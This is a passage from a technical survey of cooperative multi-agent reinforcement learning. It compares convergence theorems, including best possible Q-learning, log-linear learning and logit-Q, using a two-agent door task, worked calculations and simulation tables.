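lim inf Pr(the joint policy in phase k is optimal) ≥ 1 − ε.

A smaller ε requires smaller satisfied rates, which lower the guaranteed probability φ. A lower φ requires a longer window, and a longer window requires longer phases because more scores have to be accurate at once.

The theorem is about basic policies, so a team at the optimum still experiments within each phase. With ρ = 0.05, two agents at A,A open the door about 86 per cent of the time instead of 90. The limits on d and ρ are also of little use in advance, since they depend on quantities the agents don't know, such as the gaps between the scores of different joint policies. In the door task, the smallest gap is 0.3, so d has to be below 0.15. With d = 0.075, ρ has to be below about 0.083 for the proof to hold, while the method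 of Arslan and Yüksel could tolerate a ρ of up to a third.

Theorem 2 covers agents that always use best replies with inertia when they don't draw at random. If their dissatisfied rates are also small, they reach an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in any weakly acyclic game, and the optimum if the game is also a common-interest game. The agents can run the same program without knowing which kind of game they are in.

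### Settling for good with a preset level

Theorem 3 gives a stronger result if the designer already knows roughly what a good score is. Each agent now has a fixed level instead of a window, and scores its policy by the value the team actually earns with it. Its satisfied rate must also shrink from phase to phase, fast enough that the rates have a finite sum. Suppose some joint policies beat every agent's level and all the others fall short of every agent's level. If satisfied agents keep their policies when they don't draw at random, and the phases grow fast enough, the team settles permanently on one of the good joint policies with probability 1.

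In the door task, any level between 0.6 and 0.9 separates A,A from everything else. Let x be the probability that the team is away from A,A in some phase. In the next phase, that probability is at most (1 − P)x plus the chance of a bad phase and the sum of the satisfied rates. Both added terms have finite sums over all phases, so x does too. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the team is away from A,A in only finitely many phases.

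The result depends on the level. At 0.5, both A,A and B,B qualify, and the team may settle on B,B permanently. At 0.95, no joint policy qualifies, so the agents are never satisfied. Theorem 3 also covers that case. It shows that agents that use best replies with inertia and rarely draw at random spend most of their time at equilibria in any weakly acyclic game, but they may be at either A,A or B,B.

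The 2019 version contains an even simpler variant, in which agents don't experiment within phases. Each agent estimates the value of its own policy, keeps it if the estimate is above the level, and otherwise draws another at random. If the level lies between the best and second-best scores and the phases grow without limit, the probability that the team is at an optimum tends to 1. Because nobody experiments, this holds for the actions as well as the policies. Two agents in the door task would need four phases on average to find A,A.

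### A game with three wrong equilibria

Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a team of two agents, each with actions 1 and 2, in a game with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.8. In state 1, the team gets −1 if the actions match and −3 otherwise. In state 2, it gets −13 if both agents choose 2 and −10 otherwise. If both agents choose the number of the current state, the next state is 1 with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the next state is 2 with probability 0.95. To leave state 2 reliably, the agents therefore have to accept −13 instead of −10.

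Under the optimal joint policy, both agents choose the number that matches the state, and the values of the two states sum to −26.8. There are three other equilibria. The sum is −55 if both agents always choose 1, −70 if both always choose 2, and −87.4 if both always choose the number that doesn't match the state. A method that guarantees only an equilibrium could end at any of the four.

Two of the four experimental cases, A and B, used the windowed algorithm. In case B, the window was 50 phases of 5,000 steps. Dissatisfied agents always drew a policy at random (ω = 1), and satisfied agents that did not draw at random kept theirs. Each agent has 2² = 4 policies, so P is (1/4)² = 0.0625, and S is 2σ. In case A, the window was 30 phases of 10,000 steps, ω was only σ + 0.1, and agents that did not draw at random used best replies with inertia. The table shows the share of time at the optimum,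 the bound 1 − S/(S + P) and, for case B, the exact share for the idealised team.

| Satisfied rate σ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, bound | 0.385 | 0.758 | 0.862 | 0.969 |
| Case B, idealised team | 0.459 | 0.807 | 0.893 | 0.977 |
| Case B, measured | 0.432 | 0.776 | 0.864 | 0.952 |
| Case A, bound | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.242 |
| Case A, measured | 0.638 | 0.902 | 0.922 | 0.972 |

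The last measurement in case B is below the bound, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The bound assumes idealised agents that always know whether they are at the optimum, while real agents sometimes score low there by chance and leave. With σ = 0.001, the idealised agents leave the optimum about once in 670 phases, and about one extra departure every 600 phases would explain the measured 0.952. With σ = 0.05, they leave about once in 14 phases, so a few mistaken departures make little difference. These mistakes become rarer only with longer phases, not with a smaller σ, so in the theorem the required phase length can depend on σ.

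The window in case B was also far shorter than the proof requires. With σ = 0.001, the formula in the proof gives about 440 million phases, while the simulation used 50. The formula is very pessimistic because it covers the case where a team finds the optimum only if both satisfied agents happen to draw at random in the same phase. Dissatisfied agents in case B find the optimum in 16 phases on average, and about 4 per cent of their searches last longer than 50.

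In case A the bound is almost worthless, and the agents did much better than it promises. It counts only jumps in which every agent draws the right policy at once, and ignores the help from best replies. Cases C and D, which used a preset level of −30, show the same effect. With σ = 0.05, the agents that used best replies were at the optimum 65 per cent of the time, while those that otherwise kept their policies were there 24 per cent of the time. (These agents kept σ constant, so the experiment did not test the permanent settling in Theorem 3.)

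### Random search with a proof

Four policies per agent is very few. An agent with 30 states and 4 actions has 4³⁰ policies, about 10¹⁸, and two such agents have about 1.3 × 10³⁶ joint policies. If only one of these is optimal and dissatisfied agents always draw at random, they need about that many phases on average to find it. At a billion phases per second, that would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. For the bound to guarantee 95 per cent, each satisfied rate would have to be about 2 × 10⁻³⁸, so a team that had settled for the wrong standard would in practice never leave it.

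The algorithm's only large requirement is time. An agent stores 120 Q-values and W past scores, and it can draw a random policy by drawing one action for each state, without listing the 10¹⁸ policies. For practical purposes, the method is random search with a proof that it reaches the optimum, but the proof doesn't guarantee a useful speed.

Part of this difficulty comes from how little independent learners can see. Kiremitci and colleagues note that in general stochastic games, finding the best equilibrium by anything other than exhaustive search is prohibitively hard, even for a central computer that knows the whole game. The problem is much easier for a team. A central learner that sees both agents' actions needs only 30 × 16 = 480 joint Q-values to find the optimal joint policy, and it can improve the choice in each state separately. Independent learners judge a whole policy by a single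 number, so they can't tell which state's action to change.

Best replies speed up the search when one agent's change is enough to make the optimal action the others' best reply. Suppose that two dissatisfied agents are at B,B in the door task with ω = 0.1 and inertia 0.5. The chance that both draw A in the same phase is 0.25 per cent. But if only one draws A, the other's best reply becomes A, and about half the time it switches before the first agent goes back. This raises the chance of escape to about 5 per cent per phase. Best replies help less as the team grows. If ten agents all have to choose A, best replies lead to the optimum only once at least nine of them have chosen it, which is true of 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

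Phases also have to be longer than before, because a score adds up errors from every state, including states the team rarely visits. With 30 states, errors in the same direction make the score 30 times as inaccurate as a single value. In the bound of Gao and colleagues, the main term of the phase length grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so cutting that error to a thirtieth could make the term 900 times as large.

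### The shared clock

In the journal version, agents can use different windows, tolerances and rates, but their phase lengths must be the same. If agent 2 changes its policy halfway through agent 1's phase, agent 1's score mixes the results of two joint policies, so agent 1 may abandon a good policy because its partner's old policy lowered the score.

In their 2023 paper on learners without a common clock, Yongacoglu and colleagues write that constant step sizes can also let the optimal method work without one, but they don't prove it. The adaptation would need care because constant step sizes keep every score fluctuating, and the level depends on the highest score. With a step size of 0.08, an agent's score at A,A in the door task varies around 0.88 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best of 50 such scores is usually well above 0.88, so the agent would often be dissatisfied with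 the optimum. A much smaller step size avoids this, but the agent then takes longer to forget its partner's old policy, so phases must be longer again.

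## Best possible Q-learning, which maximises over the teammates' policies

In best possible Q-learning, by Jiang and Lu, each agent values every action in every state separately, whereas the agents of Yongacoglu and colleagues score a whole policy at once. An action's value is the average result the agent would get if its teammates responded as well as possible. Distributed Q-learning also assumes that teammates respond as well as possible, but it values an action by its best single outcome, so a lucky result is counted as good teamwork.

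### An average inside a maximum

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. The teammates could respond with any combination a₋ᵢ, and each combination gives agent i one set of induced transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The best possible operator is an update rule that works out the expected value under each of these sets and keeps the highest:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [R(s, s′) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)].

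The outer maximum is over the teammates' combinations of actions a₋ᵢ, the sum is over next states s′, and the inner maximum is over the agent's own next actions b.

Teammates with random policies would produce further sets of probabilities. Jiang and Lu leave these out because a unique optimal joint policy is always deterministic. Including them would not change the maximum, since the expected value under a random mixture is an average of the values under the combinations in it.

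In the door task, A opens the door with probability 0.9 if the teammate plays A and never if the teammate plays B, so the operator keeps the higher value, 0.9. For B the two probabilities are 0 and 0.6, and the operator keeps 0.6. Both agents then choose A. The table compares these values with those of distributed Q-learning and a plain Q-learner whose teammate chooses uniformly at random.

| Game | Action | Average over a random teammate | Best single outcome | Best average over the teammate's actions |
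|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door task | A | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 |
| | B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Door task with C | A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.9 |
| | B or C | 0.40 | 1 | 0.6 |

I2Q and the MaxMax Q-learning of Zhu and colleagues give A and B the same values as distributed Q-learning. The best possible operator instead averages over chance before taking the maximum over the teammates' decisions. In the partly random climbing game, where b,b gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, it values b at 7 and a at 11, so the agents correctly choose a.

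When nothing is random, each set of probabilities contains a single next state, so the average has no effect and the operator gives the same values as distributed Q-learning. When there is only one agent, there is only one set, so the maximum has no effect and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, as Jiang and colleagues point out. They hope for a single algorithm that works with one agent or several.

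### Why the values converge

Let Mᵢ(s, aᵢ) be the joint Q-value of aᵢ and the teammates' best response to it. Jiang and Lu prove that Qᵢ converges to Mᵢ. As in distributed Q-learning, every value starts at the lowest possible return, so at first no value exceeds its target.

Suppose no value exceeds its target after k updates. Then in any next state s′, the agent's highest value is at most the highest Mᵢ(s′, b), which is the optimal value of s′. So for every combination a₋ᵢ, the expected value the agent computes is at most the joint Q-value Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The highest of these is at most Mᵢ(s, aᵢ), so the agent's new value doesn't exceed its target either. By induction, no value ever exceeds its target.

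It remains to show that the values rise all the way to Mᵢ. Let D be the largest shortfall Mᵢ − Qᵢ over all states and actions. The operator's maximum is taken over combinations that include the teammates' best response. Under that response, the computed value is below Mᵢ(s, aᵢ) by at most γD, because the only error comes from the agent's values for the next states, which are at most D too low. The maximum over all combinations is at least as high, so each update of the whole table leaves a shortfall of at most γD. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 10 at the start and below 0.01 after 66 updates.

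The operator maximises over all the policies the teammates could follow. That set stays the same while they learn, so the argument does not depend on their current policies.

In the version of the door task where the agents walk back to the start and try again, with γ = 0.9, the value of A converges to 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74 and the value of B to 0.6 + 0.81 × 4.74 = 4.44. The value of B is the return from playing B,B once and A,A ever after, so the two values still differ by 0.3.

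### One set of probabilities at a time

An independent learner cannot carry out this update directly, because it does not see which combination its teammates chose and so cannot list the sets. Jiang and Lu therefore simplify the operator. At each update the agent works with one possible set of transition probabilities, P̃ᵢ, and computes

Qᵢᵉ(s, aᵢ) = Σ P̃ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) [R(s, s′) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)].

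It then keeps the better of the old value and the new one:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), Qᵢᵉ(s, aᵢ) }.

The values now never fall, and by the same induction they never exceed their targets, so each one converges to a limit. If the agent keeps returning to every possible set, no limit can be lower than the expected value computed from the limits under the teammates' best response, because the next use of the set for that response would raise the value above its limit. The largest amount D by which a limit falls short of its target is therefore at most γD, so D must be zero and the values converge to their targets.

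Low starting values matter much more for the simplified operator than for the full one. The full operator recomputes every value at each update, so it would converge from any starting values. The simplified one cannot lower a value, so an agent that started with B at 0.95 in the door task would always prefer B.

### Collecting one average per phase

Each agent has to collect experience generated by a single set of transition probabilities. In the tabular version, Jiang and Lu divide training into phases and have each agent play one deterministic policy throughout a phase, so the joint action in each state stays the same. The policy assigns a randomly chosen action to some states and the highest-valued action to the rest. Each agent keeps the experience from each phase in a separate store. It then picks one of its stores, old or new, and applies the simplified update to the averages from that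 store.

In the door task, suppose the agents play A,B in the first phase, B,B in the second and A,A in the third. Agent 1 values A at 0 after the first phase and B at 0.6 after the second, and both agents value A at about 0.9 after the third. From then on both prefer A, whatever either of them does in later phases, so a single phase at A,A is enough to move the team out of the equilibrium at B,B.

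The agents need their old stores because the value of a next state can rise later. If a team tries the right joint action in state 1 before it has learned what to do in state 2, the first average for state 1 is too low. Each agent then has to recompute that average from the same store once it learns that state 2 is worth more.

This search is far shorter than a search through whole policies. With four agents, four actions each and 30 states, there are about 1.8 × 10⁷² deterministic joint policies, and an agent that judges whole policies may have to wait for one particular policy. Under the best possible update, the optimal joint action only has to come up once in each state, in any phase. The values of the other actions stay below their targets, which are lower than the value of the optimal action if the optimum is unique. If all agents draw a new action in every state at the start of each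 phase, it takes about 1,000 phases on average for the optimal one of the 256 joint actions to come up in all 30 states.

The number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, one particular joint action in a single state would take almost ten million phases on average to come up. The theorem requires every possible set to come up, which takes even longer.

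The agents' phases have to line up, but misalignment does less harm here than in the methods that compare best replies or scores. If a teammate changes its action halfway through an agent's phase, the agent averages the results of two joint actions, and in expectation that average cannot exceed the better one. The mixed store may be useless, but it doesn't raise the value above its target. The method can succeed as long as teammates keep their actions fixed throughout some phases.

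### Rewards that depend on where the team arrives

The operator distinguishes the teammates' responses only by the next states they lead to, so Jiang and Lu assume that the reward depends only on the state and the next state. The 3×3 game with penalties of −12 violates this assumption when written with a single state, because every joint action leads to the same next state but the rewards differ.

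The usual remedy is to make joint actions with different rewards lead to different next states. In the random games on which Jiang and Lu tested I2Q, each joint action leads to its own state, and the door task has separate states for open and shut. With such states added, the operator values action 1 in the 3×3 game at 8 and the other actions at 0. The assumption also matters less for the tabular version than for the theorem. In a given state, all the rewards in one store come from the same joint action, so their average is right even if the reward depends directly on that joint action.

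### When two joint policies are optimal

The abstract of the 2023 preprint claims convergence to the optimal joint policy without further conditions, but that of the version Jiang and Lu published in 2025 adds "when there is only one optimal joint policy". This condition is necessary because, if B,B also opened the door with probability 0.9, two agents that broke the tie independently would succeed only 45 per cent of the time, less often than at B,B in the original task.

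A fixed rule such as "take the first action on the list" would solve this example if both agents list the actions in the same order. But it fails if the door opens for A,B and B,A instead, because both agents would take A.

Jiang and Lu again propose the small shared random reward from I2Q, but it does not break the tie between A,A and B,B, because both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

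The remedy can be slow even when it works. Suppose B,B instead opens a side door with probability 0.9, also for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a total permitted loss of 0.1, each addition is at most 0.01, and the values of the two joint actions typically end up about 0.003 apart. An agent needs about 160,000 attempts at each joint action to reduce the standard error of each average to a quarter of that difference. Larger additions would let agents tell the values apart in fewer attempts, but the team might then give up more of the true reward.

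The agents could also coordinate by storing a policy, as in distributed Q-learning. If they all processed the same batches of experience in the same order, their highest values in a state would rise at the same update. Each agent could then store the action it had played in that batch, and the stored actions would always form a joint action that the team had tried. But the agents would have to agree on the order, whereas in the tabular method each agent chooses for itself which stores of experience to use.

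Jiang and Lu wrote in 2022 that I2Q "can easily solve tasks with multiple optimal joint policies". In a 2024 survey, Jiang and colleagues listed the problem as an open question and called coordination without communication or preset rules "quite a challenge". The survey's assessment fits the door task better.

### A maximum that never forgets a lucky batch

The convergence proof uses exact expected values, but a real agent must estimate them from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it computes each average from five attempts at B while the teammate also plays B. All five succeed with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078. Over 50 such batches, this happens at least once with probability 0.98, and the agent's value for B then rises to 1 and stays there. Its value for A reaches 1 even sooner, so the agent cannot tell the two actions apart, as in distributed Q-learning.

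Larger batches help. The table shows the highest of 50 batch averages, on average, when the teammate always matches the agent's action.

| Attempts per batch | Value of A | Value of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Exact averages | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With batches of 20, the agents already choose correctly in more than 99 per cent of cases, although both values are too high. But any fixed batch size can eventually fail. A batch of 20 successes at B occurs about once in 27,000 batches, and after it A and B both have the value 1.

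Plain Q-learning overestimates too, because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates of the values of its own next actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this over-estimation as inherent in Q-learning and analyses it using a state with two available actions. A plain learner keeps averaging, however, so later experience pulls an inflated estimate back down, whereas the simplified operator never lowers an estimate. In a task with many steps, each inflated value is also averaged into the estimates for the states that lead to it. With γ = 0.9, an excess of 0.1 at every step can add up to 1.

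The required batch size grows slowly with the number of batches. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its expected value, about 220 attempts per batch are enough to keep all 100 batch averages in the door task within 0.15 of their true values with probability 0.99. A million batches need only about 425 attempts each.

Even so, the agents can't be certain to end at the optimum. In Arslan and Yüksel's method, the team returns to an equilibrium after any finite number of bad phases. Here one bad batch can permanently prevent the agents from settling on the optimum. If the first batch at B contains only successes, B keeps the value 1, and A can at best tie with it. This has a positive probability however large the later batches are. A guarantee for agents that learn from samples would therefore have to take the form "optimal with probability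 at least 1 − ε", unless the agents could discard old results. Yongacoglu and colleagues have their agents forget old scores for the same reason.

### Letting the values fall a little

The neural network version of best possible Q-learning allows limited forgetting. One network estimates the average value Qᵢᵉ. A second network holds Qᵢ, which moves towards Qᵢᵉ with weight 1 when Qᵢᵉ is higher and with a smaller weight λ when Qᵢᵉ is lower. The values never fall if λ = 0, as in the simplified operator, and the agent follows the average if λ = 1.

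This resembles hysteretic learning, which also gives less weight to results below the current estimate, but hysteretic learning judges each outcome singly, whereas this method judges an average. If the teammate in the door task with the extra action C picks one of the three actions at random for each phase, and the averages are exact, the value of A settles at 0.9/(1 + 2λ) and the value of B at 0.6/(1 + λ/2).

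| Method | Value of A | Value of B or C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible update, λ = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | A |
| Hysteretic learning, bad results weighted 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | B or C |
| Plain averaging | 0.30 | 0.40 | B or C |

A stays ahead as long as λ is below 0.4. Hysteretic learning chooses wrongly because it treats failures from bad luck the same as failures from a mismatch. Once an agent has averaged over luck, the remaining low values come from its teammates, and it can safely discount them.

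The neural version loses part of this advantage because each agent keeps only one store of experience, as a plain independent learner does. Jiang and colleagues explain that separate stores would use experience inefficiently. They argue that the agent still meets different transition probabilities over time, because the contents of the single store change as the teammates learn.

Whether the neural version encounters the right teammate policy depends on how the teammates behave. As long as the stored attempts come from teammates that chose uniformly among A, B and C, the averages are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, and taking a maximum over such averages changes nothing. For A's average to exceed 0.6, the highest true value B can have, the teammate must have played A in more than two thirds of the stored attempts in which the agent played A. No theorem guarantees this, so the convergence proof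 does not extend to the neural version.

### Tests with the full state

Jiang and Lu tested the tabular version of best possible Q-learning on 20 randomly generated games, each with 30 states and four agents choosing from four actions, which gives 256 joint actions per state. It earned more reward than plain independent Q-learning and hysteretic learning.

Random games are hard for a learner that averages over random teammates. Suppose the joint Q-values in a state were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and each of an agent's actions could combine with 64 responses. The averages over those responses would differ from one action to another by about 0.036 purely by chance, while having the best joint action among the 64 raises an average by only about 0.008. The averages are therefore almost no help in locating the best joint action, which a learner that maximises over the responses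 finds directly.

The size of the stores also affected the results, because small stores gave inaccurate averages and with very large ones the agents got through too few different joint policies in the same total time. The games don't test the uniqueness condition, since random rewards almost never produce an exact tie. Ties are much more common in designed tasks, where two doors or two routes may be identical.

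Jiang and Lu tested the neural version on a noisier form of the three-agent line game they had used to test I2Q. The wide ring is worth about 30 per episode and the centre about 100. They ran each method with eight random seeds. Plain independent learners always ended in the ring, and hysteretic learners almost never left it. Best possible Q-learning escaped the ring in more than four of the eight runs at every noise level.

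Each run ended near either 30 or 100, so the average reward doesn't describe any of them well. Five successes in only eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 25 and 91 per cent. The result supports the idea behind the method, but it shows that the neural version doesn't reach the optimum reliably, even in a game with three agents and a fully visible state.

In these tests, agents with λ = 0 overestimated badly and their performance collapsed, as the calculation with batches of five suggests. With a large λ, they lost the optimism that lets them leave the ring. A designer has to find a value in between by experiment, because the right one depends on how noisy the averages are and how often the teammates cooperate.

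### Two claims to be first

Jiang and Lu claimed to be first, but Yongacoglu and colleagues had made their own claim to be first four years earlier, in a paper that Jiang and Lu do not cite.

Their 2024 survey describes the 2019 theorem, which covers every team, but only in the chapter on agents with individual rewards. Its list of open questions omits that theorem and names only best possible Q-learning as a method that reaches the optimum with a shared reward. The survey also says that the idealised process of Yongacoglu and colleagues ends at an optimum "with probability one", but they prove this only with probability 1 − ε.

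The table compares the two theorems.

| | Yongacoglu and colleagues | Jiang and Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the theorem | a complete algorithm that learns from samples | an update rule with exact expected values |
| What the theorem delivers | an optimal joint policy with probability at least 1 − ε in the long run | individual Q-values that converge to known limits |
| Several optimal joint policies | allowed | excluded |
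| Games | common-interest games, including all teams | teams whose reward depends on the state and next state |
| What has to come up by chance | a whole optimal joint policy | every teammate response in every state |
| Effect of a lucky estimate | disappears when the window moves on | permanent, unless λ is above zero |

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove more about what agents will do, because their theorem accounts for the errors of learning from a finite number of attempts and does not rely on lucky tie-breaking. In the door task with two equally good pairs, a team using their method spends almost all its phases at A,A or B,B.

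Jiang and Lu prove convergence for a much faster kind of search. In the game with four agents and 30 states, if each of the 1,000 or so phases must visit every state 200 times, the search takes about six million steps, which a simulator can easily run. But no one has yet proved how many steps are enough, because their proof assumes the expected values are known.

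## Noisy choices, agreed schedules and one-bit signals that select the best equilibrium

Best possible Q-learning works because each agent assumes its teammates will respond well. Game theorists found another way to select the best of several equilibria. Their agents respond to what their teammates actually did but occasionally make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. In a team, this noise favours the joint action with the highest reward.

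### Log-linear learning

Blume introduced log-linear learning in 1993. In its basic form, agents play a game with one state over and over. In each round, chance picks one agent, and all the others repeat their last actions a₋ᵢ. The chosen agent takes action aᵢ with probability

exp(R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(R(b, a₋ᵢ)/τ),

where R is the team's expected reward, b ranges over the agent's own actions and τ > 0 is the noise level. With a large τ the agent chooses almost at random. With a τ near zero it almost always takes a best reply.

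In the long run, the team plays each joint action a with a probability μ(a) proportional to exp(R(a)/τ). To see why, take two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's part. The team moves from a to a′ when chance picks agent i and agent i takes its new action, so such moves occur with frequency

μ(a) × (1/N) × exp(R(a′)/τ) / Z,

where N is the number of agents and Z is the sum over agent i's actions. Z is the same for a and a′, because the others' actions are the same in both. Swapping a and a′ therefore leaves the expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and μ stays as it is.

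For a fixed τ, the ratio of two joint actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their rewards. In the door task, A,A is exp(0.3/τ) times as likely as B,B.

| Noise τ | Share of rounds at A,A | Share at B,B | Share mismatched | Average rounds from B,B to A,A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 25% | 7% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.02% | 810 |
| 0.05 | 99.75% | 0.25% | almost none | 326,000 |

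Less noise makes the optimum more dominant but also makes the wrong equilibrium harder to leave. To leave B,B, an agent has to choose A while its partner plays B, which happens about once in 163,000 rounds when τ = 0.05. Half of these attempts fail because the same agent is randomly picked again and goes back to B. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds the convergence time of log-linear learning in potential games, which include every one-state team.

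Large penalties do not stop the method from finding the optimum. In the climbing game with τ = 1, the team spends 97 per cent of its rounds at the optimum a,a, which plain Q-learners never come near. The team can get there from b,b without incurring the penalty of 30 if agent 1 moves to c, agent 2 moves to a, and agent 1 then moves to a.

This works because an agent compares its actions against one known choice by its partner instead of an average over many choices. The agent therefore has to know what the others just did and what each of its own actions would have earned against those choices. The agents also have to take turns revising their actions. If both agents in the door task revised in every round, with τ = 0.1, they would mismatch 9 per cent of the time instead of 0.02 per cent.

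*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists among the assumptions of log-linear learning that agents take turns and can choose any action in any round. Marden and Shamma had relaxed each assumption separately in 2012, and the 2018 paper gives an algorithm that drops both at once. Marden and Shamma also gave a version for agents that see only their own rewards, but their results all concern games with one state, where an action has no effect on later rounds.

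### Logit-Q, the same rule on learned values

Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, extended the rule to random state changes. They treat each state as a small game of its own, whose payoffs are the current estimates of the joint Q-values. When the team visits a state, the agents apply log-linear learning to that game, and the agents that are not revising repeat the action they last took in that state. Afterwards each agent updates its estimate for the joint action just played:

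Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ v(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here β is a step size and v(s′) is the value of the next state under the team's past play there. An agent can measure past play by averaging over all the joint actions the team has played in s′, or by counting only the most frequent one, which leaves out most of the noise.

The payoffs of these small games change as the agents learn, so the argument for a fixed game doesn't apply directly. Donmez and colleagues make the step sizes shrink slightly faster than 1/n, so the estimates change ever more slowly. Only for the proof, they divide time into increasingly long stretches and compare the real team in each stretch with an imaginary one whose estimates stay frozen. The two teams behave more and more alike, and the frozen one follows the exponential distribution above. The agents don't need common phases, whereas those of Yongacoglu and colleagues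 do.

The theorem holds for every stochastic team in which all states remain reachable under every deterministic joint policy. With probability 1, the estimates end within an error e of the true joint Q-values, and the value of the estimated play ends within (1 + γ)e/(γ(1 − γ)) of the optimum. If the agents take turns and count only the most frequent joint action, e is zero and the estimated play becomes optimal. If they average over all past play, e is γτ ln|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of joint actions. If each agent instead decides at random whether to revise, the error also depends on how often two agents revise at the same time.

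The bound for averaged play is loose. If the door task is written as one state with expected rewards, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, the bound on the lost value is about 13, which is more than the 10 that any policy could earn with rewards of at most 1. The team's actual loss is about 0.007, because it plays B,B only 0.25 per cent of the time.

Donmez and colleagues also simulated a team of three agents, each with two actions, in an environment with three states. All four variants of the method came close to the optimal values within a million steps. The variants without turns were noisier early on, until the effect of the agents' different starting estimates faded.

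Every agent in logit-Q sees the joint action at every step and keeps a value for every combination of actions, which makes it what Claus and Boutilier call a joint-action learner. The theorem solves the problem of choosing among equilibria, which joint-action learners also face, but it drops the restriction that makes independent learning hard, namely that agents cannot see each other's actions.

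### Other selection rules, state by state

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm with an interchangeable selection rule, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps H. For every step and state, one part of the algorithm learns the joint Q-values, and another applies a rule from the theory of one-state games to them.

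The theorem covers any rule whose noise lets the team reach every joint action and whose mistake probabilities shrink like powers of a noise level ε. As ε goes to zero, the team plays in each state only the joint actions the rule would select in a one-state game with those Q-values as payoffs. With log-linear learning, a team ends up playing the optimal joint policy.

The proof works backwards from the last step of the task, where the payoffs are just the rewards. These never change, so the one-state theory applies. The average value of each last state therefore converges, and so do the Q-values one step earlier. Zhang and colleagues show that a rule applied to converging payoffs has the same long-run behaviour as one applied to their limits. They then repeat the argument for each earlier step.

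The choice of learning rule matters when agents don't share a reward. In their two-stage stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate in both stages receive 3.75 each, and two who both hunt hares receive 1 each. Log-linear learning led both to hunt hares. It maximises a function that tracks how much an agent gains by changing only its own action, and that function is higher when both hunt hares. In a team, this function is the shared reward itself, so the problem can't arise.

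A second rule, by Marden and colleagues, reached the stag outcome. Each agent is either content or discontent. A discontent agent acts at random, while a content one almost always repeats its last action. After a change, an agent that receives reward r becomes content with probability ε^(1−r). If r is the expected reward and ε = 0.01, both agents in the door task would become content with probability 0.40 after A,A, 0.025 after B,B and 0.0001 after a mismatch.

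In a one-state game without chance, an agent needs only its own reward to follow this rule. But in the real door task, a single attempt gives a reward of 1 or 0, and a 1 looks equally good after A,A and B,B. The framework instead applies the rule to learned values of joint actions, which average out the luck. Zhang and colleagues state that their agents must therefore observe the others' actions and store values for all combinations, which earlier decentralised methods avoid. They give no rate of convergence.

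In another group of methods, agents guess their teammates' policies and test the guesses. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) covers one-state games. Each agent plays a slightly noisy best reply to its belief and compares the belief with the actions it saw. If the belief fails the test, the agent replaces it with a random one. The agent also occasionally replaces a belief that passes, more often when it earns little. In the long run, this selects approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value any agent gets. In a team, these are the approximate equilibria with the highest shared value.

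*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends this to random state changes. The result holds even if agents see only their own payoffs, provided these are informative enough to test a belief. They are informative enough in the door task, because an agent that plays A can infer its partner's policy from how often it succeeds. But an agent must also calculate a best reply to any belief, including one about behaviour it has never encountered, using the full reward function and transition probabilities, which an independent learner does not know.

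### What agents achieve with rewards alone

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, remove all of this extra information. Each agent sees only the state, its own action and its own reward, and the agents don't need a common clock. The same algorithm also works in two-player zero-sum games.

Each agent updates three quantities at different speeds. The estimated individual Q-value of each action changes fastest. The agent divides each Q-value update by the probability of the action it took, so that estimates for rarely tried actions change as fast on average as those for common ones. The agent's policy moves more slowly towards the action with the highest estimate, with some exploration at rate ε. The estimated value of each state changes slowest. These differences in speed let the Q-values follow the teammates'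 changing policies, and let the policies adapt before the state values have moved much.

For a team, the theorem also requires that any joint action can lead from any state to any other. Then, with probability 1, the amount any agent can gain by changing its policy alone is, in the long run, at most 2ε r/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest absolute reward. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, this bound is 2, while values can be as high as 10. The proof relies on each agent always moving towards higher reward. In a team these moves help everyone, so the value estimates can fall only by amounts that eventually vanish, and because the estimates are bounded, they must settle.

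The agents can settle at B,B, where each already plays its best reply, so neither policy changes. The first policy updates are also very large (the first replaces the old policy completely), so early attempts have a lot of influence over where the team ends up.

The learning speeds of the policy and the state values separate slowly. The step-size conditions for teams require the policy's step after k updates to be smaller than k^(−0.9), while the step for the state values is 1/k. After a million updates, the policy still moves less than four times as fast as the state values.

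### One bit per agent
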